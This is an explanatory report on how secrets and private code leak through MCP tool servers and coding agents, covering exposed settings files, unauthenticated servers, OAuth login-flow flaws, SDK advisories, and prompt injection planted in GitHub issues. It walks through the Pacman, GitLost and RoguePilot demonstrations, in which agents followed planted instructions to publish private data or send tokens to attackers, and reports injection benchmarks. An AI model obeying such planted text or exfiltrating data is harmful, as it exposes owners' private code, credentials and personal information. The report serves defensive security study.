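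Claude Code tries to keep the file out of repositories by adding it to a list of files that Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, ignores on the developer's machine. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, this list is not copied with the project, so it offers no protection on another machine, and it has no effect on a file already committed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have added the exposed files by hand, but Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning.

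The files can also leak through software packages. The bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of these files, 33 contained live credentials.

Existing scanners miss many of these secrets. Apiiro ran two widely used ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215. The scanners look mainly for recognizable formats, so they can miss a database password in a command if it is an ordinary word. GitHub and Slack tokens have distinctive prefixes, such as `ghp_` and `xoxb-`, which should make them easier to catch.

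### Secrets that remain in Git history

Deleting a token from a file does not delete it from the repository, because Git keeps every committed version. Suppose a developer commits a configuration file with a real token on Monday, then commits a new version with a placeholder on Tuesday. Anyone who opens the file's history can still read Monday's version, and people who copied the repository in the meantime have the token on their own machines.

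Hush examined the history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials, going back up to seven revisions. In 243 of them (3.2%), someone had removed a secret from the current file but an earlier commit still contained it. An ordinary deletion always leaves the old version in the commit history. The percentage is presumably low mostly because developers had seldom tried to remove a secret.

Rewriting the repository's history removes the token there, but not from copies that other people have already made. To end the exposure, someone has to revoke the token with the service that issued it, and many owners do not. GitGuardian found that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Automatic revocation by GitHub and Slack covers only their own tokens. Of the literal secrets that Hush found, 55% had no format that would identify the issuer,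 including 31% that it classified as bearer tokens for companies' internal tool servers. An outsider who finds a secret with no identifiable issuer may not know whom to warn.

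## How tool servers check who is calling, and where the checks fail

A tool server uses its token for every caller it accepts. If it accepts everyone, a stranger can read private code or messages without seeing the token, so storing the token carefully isn't enough. A login is supposed to prevent this, but many remote servers have none, and in the largest test of MCP login flows so far, every server tested had at least one fault.

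### Servers that accept any caller

Suppose a team sets up a remote tool server with a Slack bot token and invites the bot to three private channels. The server requires no credentials from callers. A stranger who finds its address can request the list of tools and then call the one that fetches message history. The server attaches the bot token, Slack returns the messages, and the server passes them on. The stranger has the bot's rights in those channels, including posting if the token has that scope. Slack can't distinguish the stranger from the team, because all the calls come from the same server with the same token. Restricting the token to certain IP addresses doesn't help, since the server's address is an approved one.

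*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces the missing logins to the way MCP developed. The protocol's designers had local servers in mind, which other machines cannot reach. A developer who moves such a server to a cloud host loses that protection, and hosts such as Vercel and Hugging Face Spaces provide a public address without requiring a login. Padilla wants the libraries that programmers use to build MCP software to turn on OAuth by default for servers on the web.

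Even a server on the user's own computer can be open to strangers if it communicates over HTTP. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes a weakness that exposed servers built with the official Python kit to DNS rebinding. In this attack, the user visits a malicious website whose domain name first points to the attacker's machine and then to the user's own. The browser treats both as the same site, so code on the page can send requests to the local tool server. The attack only worked on servers with no login, and the kit left its protection against the attack off by default.

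### Two counts of open servers

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues, a team led from Fudan University, published a census of remote MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidate addresses using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each address MCP's opening handshake, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

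Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The exception was the customer-records server described earlier, which exposed more than 5,000 records. Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of open servers they examined, so readers can't tell from the study how many of the 3,233 servers expose anything valuable. The search engines also miss servers on private networks.

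In a study from August 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including software registries and directories of tool servers, and confirmed 640 live servers during July. Padilla audited 414 of them in detail and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Padilla nevertheless calls the 91.8% of servers without OAuth "unauthenticated" in the discussion. Padilla counted servers with no credential check separately in only one of four measurement runs, and found 106 among 464.

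| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No login of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
| No OAuth, with or without another login | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |

Padilla's method probably inflates the 91.8%, because the discovery program confirmed only servers that completed the handshake and set aside any that returned an authentication error. A server that follows MCP's OAuth procedure normally returns such an error to a caller without a token, so the program would have excluded many OAuth servers before the audit began.

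The same exclusion should inflate the share of servers with no login, so 22.8% is surprisingly low. The difference may come from the sources. Directories list servers that someone wants others to use, while internet scans also pick up forgotten experiments. The census is the better guide to the share of remote servers with no login, since it covers far more servers and also counts those with logins.

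A fixed token is also not always much of a barrier. Padilla found servers whose tokens were predictable or even empty.

Neither study reports how many open servers hold a GitHub or Slack token. Padilla counted 687 tools across the 640 servers whose names and descriptions suggested that they run shell commands for any caller. Such a tool is especially dangerous on a server that keeps its platform token in an environment variable, because a caller can print the token with one command and then use it without going through the server.

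Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were offline three days later. Taking a server offline ends strangers' access to it but doesn't revoke any tokens they took from it.

### Logging in twice

A remote server can use OAuth to identify its callers. When the server also needs access to the user's GitHub or Slack account, the user goes through two logins, one inside the other. For example, a developer might connect a code editor to a tool server that needs access to the developer's GitHub account. An independent company runs both the tool server and the login server that issues client tokens.

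1. **Discovery.** The editor calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and points the editor to its login server, which publishes the addresses for registering, signing in and exchanging codes. The editor has to check that these details really belong to that login server. Otherwise a hostile tool server can make the editor send its login code to an attacker.

2. **Registration.** The editor gets a client ID, which identifies it to the login server, and registers a redirect address, where the browser should deliver the result of the login. The login server should restrict the addresses it accepts. If it accepts any address, an attacker can register their own and collect other people's login codes.

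3. **Consent.** The editor opens the login page in the browser and sends along its client ID, its redirect address, a random string called the state value, and a PKCE challenge. The login server checks that the redirect address exactly matches the registered one and shows the developer which program is asking. Without the exact match, an attacker can change the address in the link and receive the code.

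4. **Login to GitHub.** The tool server now sends the browser to GitHub with its own client ID and a new state value. The developer approves, and GitHub sends the browser back with a code that the tool server exchanges for a platform token. The state value should prove that the browser coming back is the one that gave consent in step 3. If the server doesn't check this, an attacker's program can end up connected to the developer's GitHub account.

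5. **Code exchange.** The login server sends the browser back to the editor with a code of its own and the editor's original state value. The editor checks the state value, then sends the code and its PKCE verifier to the login server, which returns a client token. Without PKCE, someone who intercepts the code can exchange it first.

6. **Use.** The editor attaches the client token to every call. The tool server checks the token's audience, the service for which the login server issued it, and then calls GitHub with the stored platform token. A server that skips the audience check may accept a token stolen from some other service.

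In PKCE, the editor creates a random string, the verifier, and sends only a hash of it, the challenge, in step 3. Nobody can feasibly work out the verifier from the hash. In step 5 the editor reveals the verifier, and the login server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. In a weaker form of PKCE, called "plain", the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who saw the first request can complete the exchange.

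The state value protects against an attacker who starts a login with their own account and gets the victim's editor to finish it. If this works, the editor is connected to the attacker's account, and the victim's agent may write private code into a repository the attacker owns. An editor that checks the state value rejects the login because the value isn't one the editor sent.

The discovery step matters more for MCP than for most uses of OAuth, because one editor may connect to many tool servers, each with its own login server. A researcher who publishes as felixbillieres described an attack on an MCP development kit in which a hostile tool server lists GitHub's real sign-in page but gives the attacker's address for exchanging codes. The user sees a genuine GitHub page, but the editor then sends both the code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker, so PKCE gives no protection.

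MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 added a defence against this kind of attack (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Login servers should now include their own identifier, `iss`, in the response that carries the code. The editor must compare this with the identifier it recorded earlier and stop if the two differ, as GitHub's and the hostile server's would in the example. However, the editor may continue if the login server sends no identifier and never announced that it would, so the check works only with login servers that have adopted it. In its announcement of the revision, the project said that it expects a later version to make clients reject responses without the identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

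### Attacks through open registration

In many OAuth systems, a developer registers a program with the login server by hand. This is impractical for MCP because dozens of editors and assistants may connect to a server, including some its operator has never heard of. Many servers therefore offer dynamic client registration, which lets a program submit its details and immediately receive a client ID. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the census, 1,118 (46%) advertised it.

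Zhou and colleagues showed the danger on a server that gives coding agents access to a company's error-monitoring data. Anyone could register a client with any redirect address. An attacker could register their own address, build a login link with the new client ID, and persuade a user to open it. If the user approved, the login server would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a client token and use the tools as that user. They tested the full attack only in a controlled environment and did not take over real accounts. They obtained a CVE number for the fault.

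Two of the standard checks don't prevent this attack. The redirect address matches exactly, because the attacker registered it. PKCE also succeeds, because the attacker began the login and knows the verifier. The main remaining defence is for the user to notice something wrong on the consent page. On 72 of the 119 servers the researchers tested, that page didn't show where the browser would deliver the code.

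Zhou and colleagues recommend that login servers accept only redirect addresses that match approved patterns. They also recommend replacing dynamic registration with client ID metadata documents. The client ID is then a web address where the program's maker publishes a file listing the program's name and permitted redirect addresses. The login server fetches this file and checks the login against it. An attacker who publishes a file on their own domain still cannot add an address to a well-known editor's file.

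Metadata documents don't prevent impersonation of programs that receive the authorization code on the user's own computer, as many desktop editors do. Another program on the same machine can copy the editor's client ID and wait for the code at a local address. The Model Context Protocol rules therefore require login servers to display the hostname of the redirect address, and recommend an extra warning if the only permitted addresses are local.

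MCP's position on dynamic registration has changed quickly. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists the versions:

| Version | Main change to the login rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login rules |
| March 2025 | OAuth framework added |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents recommended for registration |
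| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated; clients must check `iss` |

The July 2026 revision was still the latest when Dhamsania wrote in mid-November. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) had set out plans for the next revision without announcing a release. Deprecation doesn't remove dynamic registration from existing servers. The protocol's policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, and login servers that don't support metadata documents may continue to offer dynamic registration.

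### Attacks on the second login

The login to GitHub or Slack creates another weakness, because the tool server usually has a single client ID there for all its users. The platform therefore identifies every request as coming from the same program, even if the request began with a client the user has never approved. The Model Context Protocol's security best practices guide describes the resulting confused-deputy attack.

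A developer connects a normal editor to the tool server and approves the server's access to GitHub. GitHub sets a cookie in the developer's browser to remember the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the tool server and sends the developer a login link for it. When the developer clicks the link, the tool server forwards the browser to GitHub, which finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The tool server completes the login and sends the authorization code to the attacker, without the developer approving anything after the click. The attacker gets a client token for the tool server rather than the GitHub token, but can use it to run the server's tools on the developer's account.

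The attack depends on four conditions: the single client ID, open registration, the platform's remembered consent, and a tool server with no consent page of its own. The last is the easiest for the server's developer to change. MCP's guide requires the server to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to ask the user to approve any new client before it contacts the platform.

A consent page can still fail if the server doesn't record which browser gave consent. Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes this fault in FastMCP, a framework for building tool servers. The attacker starts a login, approves their own malicious client, and copies the GitHub link that comes next. A victim who has used the tool server before opens the link while logged in to GitHub. GitHub sends the victim's browser straight back to the server, which doesn't check whether that browser gave the consent.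 The attacker's client then receives a code it can exchange for a token tied to the victim's GitHub account.

To prevent this, MCP's guide requires the server to create a random state value for each login and store it in the browser's session only after the user consents. When the browser returns from the platform, the server compares the value it brings back with the stored one and rejects the login unless they match. In the FastMCP attack, the victim's browser would have had no matching value. The guide also requires servers to delete each value after one use and suggests that values expire after about ten minutes.

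Zhou and colleagues found that 40 of the 81 servers with a second login used the state value to carry details between the two logins, such as the redirect address for the final code. On seven servers, including one that managed database projects and migrations, an attacker could change that address. The attacker could start a login, decode the state value, replace the redirect address with their own, and send the link to a victim. After the victim logged in, the server would forward the code to the attacker. Servers can avoid this by storing the details themselves and putting only a random reference in the state value.

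### Faults in 119 login flows

Zhou and colleagues measured how common these faults are by connecting to 119 OAuth servers from the editor VS Code and recording the traffic. Their software grouped the messages from each login and checked them for nine types of flaw. For some flaws it also sent altered requests, for example with a different redirect address or without PKCE. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one confirmed flaw.

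| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious client registration | Anyone can register any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Blind client trust | The login server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Layer inconsistency | The first login uses PKCE but the login to the outside service doesn't | 12 (10.1%) |
| Nested context pollution | An attacker can change a redirect address inside the state value | 7 (5.9%) |
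| PKCE downgrade | The login server accepts a login with no PKCE or with the "plain" form | 81 (68.1%) |
| Consent page bypass | The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Open redirect | The login server accepts an address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Weak state | The state value is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |
| Code replay | A login code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |

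The counts in the table add up to 335, but the researchers report a total of 325 and don't explain the difference. The difference is too small to affect the overall findings.

The first two rows are the registration flaws, and 115 servers (96.6%) had at least one of them. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic client registration. They started with the 1,118 that advertised it and removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 with strict enterprise access controls. Servers that require manual registration can't have the most common flaw in the table, and those with enterprise controls may well have better logins overall. The 96.6% rate therefore may not hold for all OAuth servers, let alone all tool servers.

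Seven of the nine CVE numbers that the team obtained were for open registration. Arguably, this is how the feature normally works, so counting it as a flaw makes it nearly impossible for a server to have none. Excluding all registration flaws, at least 102 of the 119 servers still had a PKCE or consent-page flaw.

Ordinary OAuth providers have similar flaws. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues, which found that 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrades worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE. The two studies used different tests, so the higher rate for MCP servers is only suggestive.

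Zhou and colleagues seem to overstate how much enforcing PKCE would help. They write that it would remove the most prevalent flaw, but by their own count malicious registration is more common. In one of their examples, a server accepted both a changed redirect address and a login without PKCE, so an attacker could send a victim an altered link and exchange the resulting code for a token. Even if the server had required PKCE, the attacker could have put their own challenge in the link and still exchanged the code. An exact check of the redirect address would have stopped the attack.

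PKCE is more useful when a genuine editor starts the login and someone else intercepts the login code, for example through another program on the same laptop. MCP requires editors to use PKCE and to refuse any login server that doesn't advertise support for it. An editor that follows this rule is protected even when it uses many of the servers that would also accept a login without PKCE, so the 68.1% figure probably overstates the risk to its users.

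### Tokens issued for another service

After login, the tool server needs a rule for which tokens to accept. A company may use one login server for its tool server, payroll system and document store, so all three receive tokens signed by that login server. If the tool server checks only the signature and expiry date, an attacker who steals a payroll token can use it to call the tool server.

The audience check prevents a tool server from accepting a token issued for a different server. MCP's *Authorization* rules require the editor to put the tool server's web address in a field called `resource`, both when it opens the login page and when it exchanges the code for a token. A login server that supports the field records the address in the token, and the tool server must reject any token issued for a different address. The editor must send the field even if the login server ignores it, but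 then the token might not specify an audience, and the tool server needs another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

GCVE's *GHSA-5h2m-4q8j-pqpj* (2026) describes a flaw in FastMCP, which did not issue tokens specifically for the server named in the `resource` field. Servers could not detect that a token was meant for a different server, so an attacker could reuse a stolen token.

A tool server can also make the opposite mistake, called token passthrough, and pass the client token on to GitHub or Slack instead of using its own platform token. This saves the developer from storing platform tokens or building a second login. MCP forbids it, and the best-practices guide gives several reasons. The platform's logs may attribute the call to the wrong program, which makes a breach harder to investigate. The token may also bypass limits or monitoring the tool server would have applied.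 And if several services accept the same token, an intruder who breaks into one of them can use it on the others.

With separate tokens, someone who steals the client token has to go through the tool server, where the operator can log the calls and cut off access. A personal access token used with GitHub's hosted server lacks this protection, because it also works directly on GitHub's API.

### Faults in the official development kits

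Developers often leave login checks to a development kit, so one fault in a kit can affect many servers. The maintainers of MCP's official Python and TypeScript kits disclosed several such faults in 2026.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), which reproduces the Python project's advisory, describes a server that checked a caller's token but not whether the session belonged to that caller. Before July's revision of the protocol, a server could give each client a session ID and expect it with later requests. Anyone with a valid token who knew another user's session ID could send requests in that session. Over MCP's current HTTP transport, the server also sent the results to the intruder. The IDs were long random strings, so an attacker would have had to find one, for instance in a log, rather than guess it. Version 1.27.2 of the project's kit records who created each session and refuses requests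 from anyone else.

The fix may not separate users who connect through the same hosted assistant, because they can all appear to the tool server as one OAuth client. The advisory tells operators in this position to make sure their token check also supplies each user's own identifier.

The July revision removed these sessions from the protocol, but servers that need to keep data between calls now issue their own reference strings. MCP's guide warns that an attacker might obtain or guess these too, so a server has to check on every call that the reference belongs to the caller, as the Python kit should have done with session IDs.

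On 20 October 2026, the TypeScript SDK project published five advisories. The most serious fault could deliver one user's results to another, according to KIberblick's German summary, *MCP-SDK* (2026). Each client numbers its requests from zero, so two clients often use the same number. If a developer had created a single server object for all clients, the SDK could match a reply to the wrong request. On a tool server for Slack, the results of one employee's search of private messages might then appear in a colleague's editor. This can happen without an attacker, even when both users have logged in correctly.

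Developers who made this mistake may have been following the instructions. Until the fix, the README examples for several of the kit's official packages used a single shared object. Version 2.3.0 prevents this sharing, so an affected server stops working properly after the update until its developer changes the code.

Both kits also had a client-side fault. If a tool server redirected a request to another website, the client followed and could send its secrets along. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists API keys in custom headers among the data the Python kit exposed this way. In the TypeScript kit, the data could include a refresh token and the client's secret. A thief might use these to get new access tokens after the current one expires, which defeats much of the purpose of short-lived tokens. Updating the TypeScript kit fixes the fault, but KIberblick advises anyone who can't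 rule out such a redirect to replace the affected keys as well.

Another October advisory concerns the audience check. The TypeScript kit's standard token check didn't verify that a token was meant for the server receiving it, although MCP had required servers to do so since June 2025. Developers could add the check themselves, but those who relied on the kit might have assumed it was already there. The new version includes the check but leaves it off by default, so a server that is updated with no other changes still accepts tokens issued for other services. Turning the check on takes two changes, and if the developer makes only the first, the server rejects every request.

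## Private code leaked through instructions planted in GitHub issues

A tool server that stores its token safely and checks every login correctly can still expose private code through prompt injection. A stranger plants instructions in text that the owner's agent reads, and the agent can then make the calls that retrieve the code for the stranger. Public GitHub issues are an easy place to plant these instructions because many developers ask agents to go through them.

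### The Invariant Labs demonstration

In May 2025 two researchers at Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, produced such a leak with GitHub's official tool server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with one public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories for personal projects. The account's owner used Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, and the tool server had access to the whole account.

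1. The attacker opened an issue in the Pacman repository. It read like a suggestion from an admirer who wanted the game's author to get more recognition, and it asked for information about the author and the author's other projects.

2. The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, an ordinary request that had nothing to do with the private repositories.

3. The agent fetched the issues through the tool server, and the attacker's text entered the conversation along with the rest.

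4. The agent followed that text and called the server again, this time to read from the private repositories. The server attached its token, as it would for any request from the owner's agent.

5. The agent put what it had found into a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could read the proposed change there, whether or not the owner ever merged it.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The token never left the tool server, so replacing it would not have helped.

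Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the leak also required someone to approve the calls. Invariant Labs argued that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

### Three conditions for a leak

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the demonstration, open-source developer Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. Willison had worried that users would create this combination by connecting several tool servers, but GitHub's server has all three parts on its own.

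Taking away any one of them would have stopped the Pacman leak. Suppose the owner had given the server a fine-grained token for the Pacman repository alone. The agent might still have followed the attacker's text, but it would have found no private repositories to read. (This works only if the agent has no other source of private data, such as a Slack server connected to the same host application.)

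The owner could instead have kept outsiders' text away from the agent. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports a proposal to add a filter to GitHub's server, so that the agent sees only text by people who can already push code to the repository. DevClass calls the idea crude because it would also hide useful bug reports written by anyone else. GitHub has since developed a more flexible filter for its own automated agents. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that this filter labels each item by its origin. For example, a collaborator's review comment counts as approved.

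The third option is to remove the agent's means of publishing. If the agent could only read, the owner's salary would have appeared only in the owner's own conversation. The operator has to find every way the agent can send data out, including comments, pull requests, web requests and links that a chat service fetches to build a preview. A classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope can't restrict an agent to reading.

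An agent can also keep write access if something prevents private data from reaching public places. GitHub Next's system also labels data for secrecy, and it allows a write only if the destination's label covers the agent's. An agent with a private repository's label therefore cannot comment on a public issue. Invariant Labs' proposal to limit each session to one repository has a similar purpose.

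The three conditions apply only to theft by an outsider. Planted text can also lead an agent with no private data to approve a bad change to public code, and agents can leak data by accident. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a leak that involved no attacker. Developers at more than 300 organizations used coding agents that needed to show reviewers screenshots of their work. The agents could not attach images to a pull request from the command line, so some put the images in public repositories. At one manufacturer, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records.

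### GitLost

In the Pacman demonstration, the owner had to ask the agent about the issues. In July 2026, the security company Noma published a test that needed no such request because it used GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that starts an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. A team writes the agent's instructions in plain language, and Claude or GitHub Copilot carries them out. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, an MCP server leaked the data in Noma's test.

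Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow with four relevant settings:

- It started when someone or some automation assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched README files from one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards against such requests failed in the test.

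Noma used its own repositories, so no customer lost data. The files Levi describes were READMEs, not source code, but an agent that can read a repository's README can normally read its code too.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested a note in GitHub's documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not added the note or replied to questions from The Register. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that GitHub's existing security guidance recommends narrow permissions and separate jobs for actions that change something. A separate job can restrict the agent to posting comments, but a permitted comment can still contain private text.

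Noma recommends giving the agent only the access it needs, restricting what it may post publicly, and separating users' text from the agent's instructions, according to IT Magazine's *GitLost*. These recommendations correspond closely to the three conditions. Separating users' text from instructions is the hardest to do fully, because the model still has to read the issue to answer it.

### RoguePilot and stolen tokens

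Planted text can sometimes get an attacker the token itself. In February 2026, Orca Security disclosed RoguePilot, a weakness in GitHub Codespaces, which provides ready-made programming environments in the cloud. According to The Hacker News, when a developer opened a codespace from an issue, the built-in Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Instructions in the issue could lead Copilot to send the environment's GitHub token to an attacker's server. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the weakness.

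The Pacman agent had no tool for reading its server's token. Copilot, by contrast, could run commands in the environment that contained one.

Other agents have had the same weakness. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan, with a team from Johns Hopkins University, extracted credentials from three agents that run in GitHub's automation system, one each from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic rated the fault in its agent as critical. GitHub first called the finding about Copilot a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid Guan $500.

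### The dispute over the cause

Invariant Labs had also described the problem it demonstrated as architectural. It found no flaw in the code of GitHub's server and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching that server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* agrees that there was no bug but emphasizes careless use more. The agent worked with the user's whole account, and the scenario assumes "a certain recklessness". DevClass adds that developers could avoid the leak by checking each action before they approve it. Expert Insights similarly attributes GitLost partly to a workflow with too many permissions.

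Invariant Labs is right that a patch has limits, because a tool call doesn't show who prompted it. A server that blocked access to private repositories after public ones had been read would also stop an owner from comparing a public project with a private one.

Invariant Labs exaggerates a little. It announces a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server, then explains that the server's code is not at fault. It also writes that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model, although the demonstration used only one model and later tests found large differences between models. The company was promoting its own product for controlling agents at the time. GitHub's secret blocking reduces the risk, though a scanner that looks for tokens would probably miss private information such as a salary.

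The broader a token's access, the more an attacker can gain. A narrower token would have prevented the Pacman leak, and in GitLost someone had to give the workflow access to the other repositories. But a developer who works on public and private projects in the same session needs access to both.

The argument about approvals is weaker. A careful owner would have had two good chances to stop the Pacman leak, first when the agent went to the private repositories and again when it opened the pull request. But DevClass itself notes that people who see many confirmation requests stop reading them. The public Claude Code settings files that Cybernews describes suggest that standing approvals are common, although many may cover only a single command. In GitLost, the workflow ran unattended, so nobody was asked for approval.

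The Pacman leak resulted from both a design limit and a misconfiguration. The model could not reliably tell the owner's request from the stranger's, and the owner had given it more access than the task required. RoguePilot was closer to a code fault because the product itself turned an issue into a prompt, and Microsoft could change that behavior.

### Attacks found on GitHub

Researchers staged the Pacman leak, GitLost and RoguePilot to show what an attacker could do. To find out what attackers have tried, Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to human readers but that an agent receives in full. They used language models to narrow the results, then checked 5,251 items by hand.

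They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen sought secrets, such as the agent's GitHub token. Sixteen tried to get an agent to do something else for the attacker, such as starring the attacker's repositories, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict on an issue or a proposed change. The manual check confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the models had labelled as attacks.

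The attacks were rare, but more than half were written for a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had apparently studied the project's configuration first. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, though criminals can use those services too.

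The census can't show how common leaks like Invariant Labs' are. The attacker in that case wrote the issue in plain view, and Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text. None of the attacks they describe includes an instruction to publish the contents of a private repository. They also counted attempts, so the 43 attacks may have produced no thefts. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still online with their text intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed but agents could still read.

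### How often current models follow planted text

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. They gave each model the issue or pull request, a short description of its job, and four simulated tools, including one for running commands and one for posting comments. Each model had one chance to respond. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the hidden instructions and did not take the same action without them.

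| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, had the weakest result. That result may be the most relevant one for public projects, because developers tend to choose small, fast models for agents that have to read every new issue. Opus had a strong result, but about half the time it gave no answer, which stops the attack and also leaves the legitimate work undone.

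A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is immune. A model that followed such text 5% of the time would still have an 11% chance of passing 43 independent tests (0.95⁴³ ≈ 0.11). These tests were not fully independent, since eleven of the attacks were copies of the same issue by one account. The attackers also had not adjusted their text to these models.

Other tests let attackers adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attempt counted as a success if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In coding scenarios, the rate across all models was 2.51%.

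Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually know less. However, the rates average in beginners' attempts and early drafts, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Newer models do much better on this kind of test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, was 20.0%. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) gives a rate of 0.41% from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The rates for repeated attempts matter on GitHub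 because an attacker can open another issue for free.

Whether an attack works also depends on where the agent finds the instructions. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran each attack five times in real GitHub workflows. Six of nine models resisted every attack when the instructions were in an issue or a pull request's description. The researchers also tried putting instructions in a configuration file that an outsider had added in a pull request. The agent's software loaded this file as if the project's owner had written it, and seven of the nine models followed both attacks, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted.

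Each attack was run only five times. By the researchers' own calculation, an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark, used only four attacks that reached the agent through a link to a repository. Four of the five models it tested followed all four, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed two. A low success rate for attacks in issue text is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if it also opens linked repositories or loads files from strangers.

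### Known thefts

No public report seems to confirm that anyone has stolen private code with a planted issue outside a test. The closest known case involves the coding agent Cline. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of its command-line program on npm. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's account of the incident as an example of prompt injection on GitHub that led indirectly to stolen credentials.

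Attackers have reached private repositories on a much larger scale with stolen tokens than with planted instructions. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Wiz traced across more than 850 compromised GitHub accounts. The attackers' tool found every repository a stolen token could open and added an automated job that exposed its secrets, without needing an AI agent to read anything. GitHub holds suspicious jobs like these for approval in public repositories, but Wiz found that they still ran in private ones.

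## Workspace messages leaked through Slack posts and link previews

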